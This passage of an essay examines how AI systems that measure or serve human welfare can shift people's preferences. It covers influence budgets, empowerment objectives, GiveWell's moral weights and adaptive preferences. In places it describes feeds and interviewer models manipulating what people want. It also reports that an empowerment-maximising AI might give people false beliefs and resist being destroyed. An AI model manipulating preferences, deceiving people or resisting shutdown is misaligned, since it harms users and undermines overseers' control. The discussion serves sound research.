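One way to test whether the interviewer influences people's answers is to give everyone the same facts but randomly assign them to interviewers with different leanings. Suppose one model is secretly instructed to favour a limit of 30 minutes and another to favour 60, and the people they interview choose 40 and 52 minutes on average. The interviewer's leaning alone can then move the average answer by 12 minutes, so if an ordinary interview gives 45, the designer should not treat that as accurate to the minute. The designer should tell participants about the instructions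 afterwards and let them answer again. The designer should also avoid rewarding the interviewing model for getting answers that are easy to satisfy.

### Later ratings, control groups and influence budgets

Asking for ratings later gives people time to notice a mistake. If Nadia sends her sister a message that an AI drafted, her opinion of it a month later is probably better evidence than her opinion when she pressed send. But a later rating will not reveal a false belief she still holds, and it will reflect any change in her preferences since then. In the example of the cooking clips and pranks, scoring both months by her preferences at the end gives 12 for the clips and 18 for the pranks, so the system has an even stronger incentive to change her preferences. Delayed ratings are therefore safer for judging single actions than for scoring a system that can alter people's values.

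A control group can show how much a system changes people. Suppose everyone initially wants 45 minutes of videos a night. After three months, people with the feed want 70 on average, and a randomly chosen control group without it wants 50. The feed accounts for 20 of the 25 extra minutes. The designer could judge the feed by the control group's preferences, which is a version of the natural-shifts rule. This would remove much of the reward for creating a taste for pranks, but the feed could still push someone like Derek into poetry.

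Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment of this kind from before the 2018 American elections. People who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Such experiments give averages, so they can't show what Nadia would have wanted without the feed. Even if she gave it up, her friends may still send her videos from it, or she may switch to another app.

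Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far a system may move people from a baseline. They define the influence at time *t* as

Δ(t) = d(average preferences with the system, average preferences under the baseline),

where *d* is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap. If the feed moves Nadia's preferred limit 5, 10 and then 15 minutes from the baseline over three months, it uses 30 of its budget. With a budget of 40 and a cap of 10, it would break the cap in the third month.

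As written, the formula compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. A system with an equal chance of raising or lowering Nadia's limit by 20 minutes would count as having no influence. Good and bad changes also count equally against the budget. Nadia's deciding to sleep more uses up as much of it as her acquiring a taste for pranks. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that how people would be without intervention can be the wrong baseline when their existing preferences involve addiction or violence, and suggest choosing a baseline to suit the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor.

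Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements. The system must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person must broadly endorse the result at the end, and when the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. These requirements work better together than alone. For example, Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, but the rule about factual beliefs would forbid it. But Paul need not have any false beliefs, so the budget would be the main protection for his love of art, and someone has to choose its size. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, and they present the framework as a sketch, without experiments.

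### Giving people options instead

A system has no direct reason to change people's preferences if its score doesn't depend on them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should maximise people's power to reach many possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from a list of conditions that it should meet. With the setting they favour, a person's power in bits is

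I = log₂ Σ C_g²,

where C_g is the chance that the person would reach goal *g* if they tried, reduced for any delay. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the chances therefore favours options that people can rely on.

The system then combines people's power in a way that protects those with least. In the 2025 version, it tries to keep the sum of 2^(−I) across people low. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss. The protection is weaker with three people. If all three start at 1 bit, and one drops to 0 while the other two rise to 3, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the gains outweigh the loss.

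Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a human from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But opening a door helps with almost any destination, so the test does not show what the system would do when it has to choose between goals.

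The proposal gives up the most by making that choice. Suppose a system can offer Nadia any one of four new video channels, or a choice between a full night's sleep and an evening with her sister. If every option is certain, the channels give her 2 bits and the other offer 1, so the system adds the channels. It does not measure how good her life is, and it would detect pain only if the pain limited what she could do. The count also depends on how the designer divides up the goals, since listing each channel separately makes video look more valuable.

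The system still needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, and a mistaken model could lead it to overrate their power. The proposal also leaves the system with some reason to manipulate people. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. It would also probably stop people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help.

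They suggest a compromise in which the system learns how likely a person is to have each goal and weights the goals accordingly. It could then find out that Nadia cares more about her sister than about new channels. But its score would depend on her preferences again, so it could raise that score by making her want whatever is easiest to reach. They also mention letting a system maximise something else, such as welfare, on condition that it never reduces people's power. This could stop it from cutting Nadia off from alternatives to the feed, but it would not stop the feed from giving her a taste for pranks, because she could still watch whatever she liked.

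## Checking whose values the measure imposes

Suppose Nadia's app no longer has any incentive to change what she wants. Its designers' opinions about how people should spend their evenings can still get into w_i, through decisions they made before she opened the app. When we worked out an index for her earlier, it narrowly favoured an earlier cut-off, because better sleep added 8.3 and sending fewer jokes to her sister took away 7.2. Four ordinary design decisions could change that result:

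| Decision | What a designer might do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which aspects of life to list | Leave out relationships with siblings | The cut-off scores +8.3 instead of +1.1 |
| Whose weights to use | Ask colleagues who care twice as much about sleep | It scores +9.4 |
| What counts as a mistake | Discard every choice she makes after 11 p.m. | Her nightly decisions to keep watching disappear |
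| Which model predicts reflection | Use one that expects everyone to want less screen time | It predicts 30 minutes when she would settle on 45 |

Each of these designers could sincerely believe that they were only measuring what Nadia wants.

### What the list leaves out

The list of aspects is the easiest of the four to inspect, because anyone can read it. GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to charities, uses "moral weights" to compare programmes that do different kinds of good. Its weights mainly cover extra consumption, lives saved and years of ill health, and GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that these can miss important benefits. For example, access to contraception may give women more autonomy and less anxiety, and surgery to repair a fistula may free a patient from stigma. A system that used only the listed outcomes would give freedom from stigma no value, though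 probably nobody at GiveWell thinks it is worthless.

Before settling on a list of aspects to measure, designers can ask people from each affected group to describe a good and a bad result in their own words, and have someone outside the team check the list for gaps. They can also remove each aspect in turn and recalculate. If removing one changes the decision, or makes a narrow result look decisive, as it does for Nadia, they need a good reason to include or exclude it.

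### Two values for the same illness

Health economists rate states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They can ask members of the public to imagine an illness, or ask the patients who have it, and patients usually give higher values. Suppose the public values a year with a chronic illness at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. A hospital can afford either to cure 100 patients for a year or to keep 60 others alive for a year without curing them:

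| | Public's values | Patients' values |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from curing one person for a year | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain from one extra year of life with the illness | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total for curing 100 people | 40 | 20 |
| Total for keeping 60 people alive | 36 | 48 |

The hospital should pay for the cure if it uses the public's values, and for the extra years of life if it uses the patients' values. Using the patients' values increases the measured benefit of extending their lives but reduces the measured benefit of curing them.

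The public may be wrong about what an illness is like. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their moods over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. But dialysis patients join waiting lists for kidney transplants, so mood evidently leaves out something they care about.

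NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, uses the public's values, while Swedish guidelines have preferred patients'. Members of the public pay for treatment and could fall ill themselves, which is a good reason to give them a say in how to spend the budget. But it doesn't make them better judges of how well off a patient is. For w_i, patients' values are the better starting point, although patients may have forgotten what full health is like. A designer should calculate the result with both sets of values and, if they lead to different decisions, also ask people who have recovered, since they have known both illness and health.

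### Staff, poor households and donors

GiveWell used to take its weights from its staff. Under the August 2019 weights, preventing the death of a child under five was worth as much as doubling 47 people's consumption for a year, and preventing the death of anyone older was worth as much as doubling 85 people's. Staff knew a lot about the programmes but had little experience of the lives of the people the programmes were meant to help.

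GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main kinds of question. In the first, people imagined that they or their child had a 20 in 1,000 chance of dying from a disease over the next ten years, and said how much they would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. The average for a child under five was $204. Since the medicine prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 people, this implies they valued a life at about $41,000.

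In the second kind, people chose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children's lives and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The two methods produced different weights:

| Source of the weights | Death under five prevented | Later death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
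| Survey: choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's revision after the survey | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a donor can either prevent one young child's death or double 100 people's consumption for a year. The extra consumption is worth more under the staff weights, but saving the child is worth more under both sets of survey weights. Comparing the options separately with each group's weights is the simplest way to check whose values determine the choice, because averaging the weights would hide the disagreement.

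The survey's figures are not very reliable, however. Only about 34% of respondents could tell that 1 in 100 is a larger risk than 2 in 1,000, although IDinsight based its results for the medicine question on the 62% who showed a basic understanding of the maths. In pilot interviews, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. At that rate, asking about a risk reduction 30 times as large would cut the estimated value of a life to one-fifteenth.

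The choices between programmes raised a different problem, because about 38% of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money. Every way of handling these answers involves a judgement by the analyst. Suppose 62 people out of 100 value a life at $30,000 and the other 38 refuse any sum. If the analyst drops the 38 as confused, the average is $30,000. If the analyst counts their answers as $10 million, the highest offer, the average is about $3.8 million. If the highest offer had been $1 million, the average would have been about $400,000. The median is $30,000 in every case. Using it allows the analyst to keep the 38 in the sample without inventing a value for their answers, but it ignores how strongly they feel.

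IDinsight used a statistical model, but the people who never switched still had a large effect on its estimates. In a document about its 2020 weights, GiveWell doubted that the survey results represented a true and credible set of preferences. It had still moved its weights towards them, partly because of separate arguments for giving health more weight.

The survey could not show how the value of preventing a death changes from one year of age to the next, so in 2020 GiveWell put the question to about 70 of its largest donors. It used their answers to adjust the two figures of 100. By July 2025, preventing a death counted for 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a person aged 40 and 12 for someone over 80. Poor households therefore influenced how GiveWell compares lives with income, while donors influenced how it compares lives of different ages. GiveWell points out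 that these donors knew little about the lives in question and were not very diverse in race, gender, income or nationality.

Accounts differ on how much the survey influenced GiveWell. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that it pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. GiveWell wrote in 2019 that the new weights had no major effect on its recommended split of money between charities that year. Both could be right if the effect came later, but IDinsight also has an interest in showing that its survey mattered.

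GiveWell then paid IDinsight to try better methods. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell put the weight for a death under five at 116 and estimated only a 15% chance that a full new survey would change it by more than half. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes the pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people more time to think, checked their understanding more thoroughly and tried rewarding honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. Nearly everyone refused to trade between cash and a young woman's access to family planning.

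After two surveys six years apart, confusion looks less likely to be the main explanation for these refusals. People may be giving the answer they think sounds decent, or they may mean what they say. IDinsight suggests letting people discuss the questions in groups, which could help show whether they mean their answers.

Asking people what they would pay can also favour those with more money. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses an analysis that would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, because wealthy residents can pay more for safety. Manski also warns that economists sometimes choose a formula for social welfare because it justifies policies they already support. A designer can guard against this by publishing the formula and the weights before calculating which policy scores highest.

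### American weights and Israeli weights

The weights in Nadia's index come from American online workers, who were not a representative sample. Age, sex, income and education explained little of the variation in their weights, so rebalancing the sample to match the American population would change the averages little. It would not correct for whatever else is unusual about people willing to answer 640 questions about trade-offs, or make the averages right for Nadia or for people in other countries.

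*Preference heterogeneity over the aspects of individual well-being* (Arad, Laufer and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with a representative sample of Israelis and 27 aspects of life. It found differences between demographic groups, and between people with different levels of well-being. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American result. For example, parents might give sleep an average weight of 1.2 and everyone else 1.0, while individuals in both groups range from 0.3 to 3. The groups would differ on average, but we would learn little about how much Nadia values sleep from knowing that she has no children.

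A designer cannot compare the two countries' weights directly if each is relative to the average aspect on its own list. Comparing the ratios between weights within each country is safer. In the American survey, a point of family health and well-being was worth about four points of sleep. If the Israeli ratio were very different, the designer would have good reason not to use American weights in Israel.

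The Israeli study also found that, for some aspects of well-being, people who already had more seemed to value a further gain more highly. Arad and colleagues argue that this is probably because people seek out what they value. Someone who loves company, for example, makes time for friends. A welfare-maximising system that missed this could conclude that a new friend is worth most to people who already have many, and help them instead of someone lonely.

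### Patient people impose patience

Designers who decide which choices count as mistakes may rely on their own tastes. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested whether people do this when they control someone else's options. They asked 303 participants in Cologne to decide which payments a future participant would be able to choose from. In one round, these were the options:

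| Paid today | Paid in six months | Participants who removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

Participants gained nothing by removing an option, and they could express an opinion by advising against it instead. Across the four main sets of options, 45% of participants required some minimum level of patience and 38% never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where participants removed options, they thought this would make the other person better off.

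Ambuehl and colleagues had measured each participant's own patience online a few days earlier. The most patient participants imposed the strictest limits on others. Among those who removed options, the most patient let others take about €1 less today than the least patient did, a fifth of the largest possible difference. If people were trying to protect others from weaknesses they had themselves, the least patient should have been the strictest.

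In a later stage, everyone had to pick one option for another person. The gap between the most and least patient rose to about €1.60, and including the people who had refused to restrict anyone barely changed it. This matters for a measure of well-being because a designer who would never remove an option from Nadia's menu still has to decide how much each option is worth to her.

Participants also overestimated how similar others were to them. As a result, among those who removed options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how others chose did not reduce the bias. They did give some weight to the other person's views, and were stricter with people who regretted their impatience than with those who were happy with it.

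The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. Smokers in Germany were less likely than non-smokers to support higher tobacco taxes in Switzerland, where they would not pay them. These participants were students, and the evidence on their own tastes is correlational. Professional designers might do better, but nothing in the experiment suggests good intentions would be enough, since most participants already had them.

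Designers can check a definition of a mistake by first recording their own habits, then having people with different habits apply the definition to the same data. If designers who watch little video classify 60% of Nadia's long evenings as mistakes, and designers who watch a lot classify 20%, the definition depends too much on the designers' own tastes. A rule that requires evidence of a false belief should give both groups similar results. The rule should also treat decisions for and against watching alike. If the system ignores Nadia's decision to keep watching at midnight because she was tired, it should also ignore a decision to delete the app when she is just as tired.

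### Whose opinions does the model reproduce?

A language model can bring in opinions that no designer chose. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group only partly closed the gap between its answers and that group's. In another 2023 study, Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers to questions about global issues were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

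Those models are now old, but the problem remains. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. This measures how the answers seem to readers, not whose opinions they match. The simulations of South Korea's debate on nuclear power compare opinions more directly, because the six models disagreed widely about the same citizens before the debate began. If a government used one of these models to predict its citizens' views, switching to another supplier's model could change which view appeared to have a majority.

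Personal data do not reliably remove these leanings, since the digital twins in several earlier tests mostly predicted what the model would have predicted for anyone. A designer can see a model's default opinions by running it with no information about the person, but it is better to compare its predictions for each group with the reconsidered answers of people left out of its training data. Suppose day workers settle on 30 minutes of video and night-shift workers on 60. If the two groups are the same size, a model that predicts 45 for everyone is right on average, but its prediction is 15 minutes too high for day workers and 15 minutes too low for night-shift workers.

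Such a check can cover only the groups the designer thinks to compare. It also requires enough people from each group to have gone through the reflection sessions, which will be hardest to arrange for small minorities and people with little free time.

### Contentment under deprivation

So far, the remedy has been to rely more on the people whose well-being the system is measuring. That can fail when people have adjusted to having very little. Preferences formed by adjusting to limited options are called adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare depends only on preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm.

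Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately learning to live with what one has, as a Stoic might. The fox doesn't decide to change his tastes, and he doesn't notice them changing. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose someone who has always preferred village life moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. If they still prefer the city after moving back to the village, they have probably learned something about the two places. If their preference switches back, it may only follow their circumstances.

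The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measures based on happiness or desire can make their deprivation look mild. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had come to expect less, not because they were so much healthier.

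A measure based on preferences can make the same mistake. Ana earns £30,000 and would give up £10,000 for full health, so her equivalent income is £20,000. Suppose that after ten more years her illness is just as bad, but she has stopped thinking about recovery and would give up only £2,000. Her equivalent income is now £28,000, so she counts as better off than Ben at £24,000, and he gets the grant.

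In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes a woman who found her husband's abuse painful and bad, but thought women had to put up with it. The woman did not know that she had rights and that he was violating them. Nussbaum argues that a preference for putting up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference for protecting one's own body. She relies on a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, whatever they currently want.

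The objection is that somebody has to write the list and decide whose contentment to distrust. Mozaffar Qizilbash's *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out that theorists often deal with adaptation by raising the standard a desire must meet to count. The higher the standard, the more actual desires fail it and the more reason a planner has to override people. Qizilbash adds that highly idealised preferences give a planner no practical guidance, though in principle they could justify interfering in a great many cases.

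Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) challenges the assumption that people with adaptive preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may believe that she deserves less. Or she may want more food but have judged that she must eat less to keep his support. In the second case, she needs better options rather than a correction to her preferences. An outsider who knows only how much she eats cannot tell which case applies. Khader still thinks that some preferences conflict with basic flourishing and that development workers may try to change them, but they should do so by deliberating with the people concerned.

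The critics are right that calling a preference adaptive does not by itself justify overruling it. Patients who rate their illness at 0.8 may have forgotten what health is like, or they may have found new friends and interests that improved their lives. Only forgetting gives a reason to distrust the 0.8. The designer should look for evidence about how the preference formed, and the best evidence usually comes from changing the person's options. If Ana tries a treatment for six months and would then give up £12,000 a year to keep it, her earlier answer of £2,000 probably understated what health was worth to her. If she would still give up only £2,000, the system should accept her answer.

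This check must also cover people the designers would not consider deprived. A lawyer who works 80 hours a week because all her colleagues do may have adapted to her circumstances as much as anyone. If the system checks for adaptation only when poor women say they are content, and never when people like its designers do, it is probably applying the designers' idea of a good life.

### Each person's own idea of a good life

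The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose pragmatic subjectivism, a way to avoid choosing one idea of a good life for everyone. They argue that, out of respect for persons, a policy to promote well-being should promote whatever the people it is meant to benefit see as good for them, without assuming any theory of what well-being is. For a hedonist that is pleasure, and for a follower of Aristotle it is excellence. They want policymakers to use people's values about their own well-being instead of all their preferences. Nadia's nightly wish for one more video would count only if it reflected something she saw as part of a good life for her.

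This approach handles some of the problems in the table at the start well. If Nadia names closeness to her sister as part of her well-being, a designer cannot leave it off the list. Her own values also replace the colleagues' weights. And because the approach is based on what she sees as good for *her*, it can exclude her preferences about other people's lives, which a simple measure of preference satisfaction would count.

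Pragmatic subjectivism is less helpful when the system has to add up different people's well-being. Suppose an earlier cut-off raises Nadia's and Ben's sleep by 8 points each, but lowers their closeness to family by 2 and their enjoyment by 5. Nadia weights these aspects 1, 3 and 0, so she gains 8 − 6 = 2. Ben, who thinks a good evening is an enjoyable one, weights them 0.5, 1 and 2, so he loses 8. The signs show that the cut-off is good for Nadia and bad for Ben by their own standards, but the total of −6 means nothing without a common scale, as with the clinic and the bus route. Pragmatic subjectivism supports letting each of them choose a setting, but it doesn't provide that scale.

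Critics also doubt that a policy can stay neutral between theories of well-being, for much the same reason Fumagalli gave against treating preferences as evidence of welfare. Haybron and Tiberius can reply that their argument rests on respect, so a government should defer to people's values even where those values are imperfect evidence. Respect is a good reason for a government to defer to people's values, but it is weaker support for treating the resulting number as an accurate measure of anyone's well-being.

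Adaptation is the hardest case, because it can affect values as well as preferences. The woman in Nussbaum's example might sincerely say that a good life for her includes enduring her husband's violence. If the system accepts this, it will record little gain from protecting her. If it overrules her, it no longer uses her own view of her good. It could instead fund a refuge, make sure she knows about it and her rights, and leave the decision to her. But someone has to pay for the refuge before anyone has evidence that she would use it, and the weights she gives today would not justify the cost.
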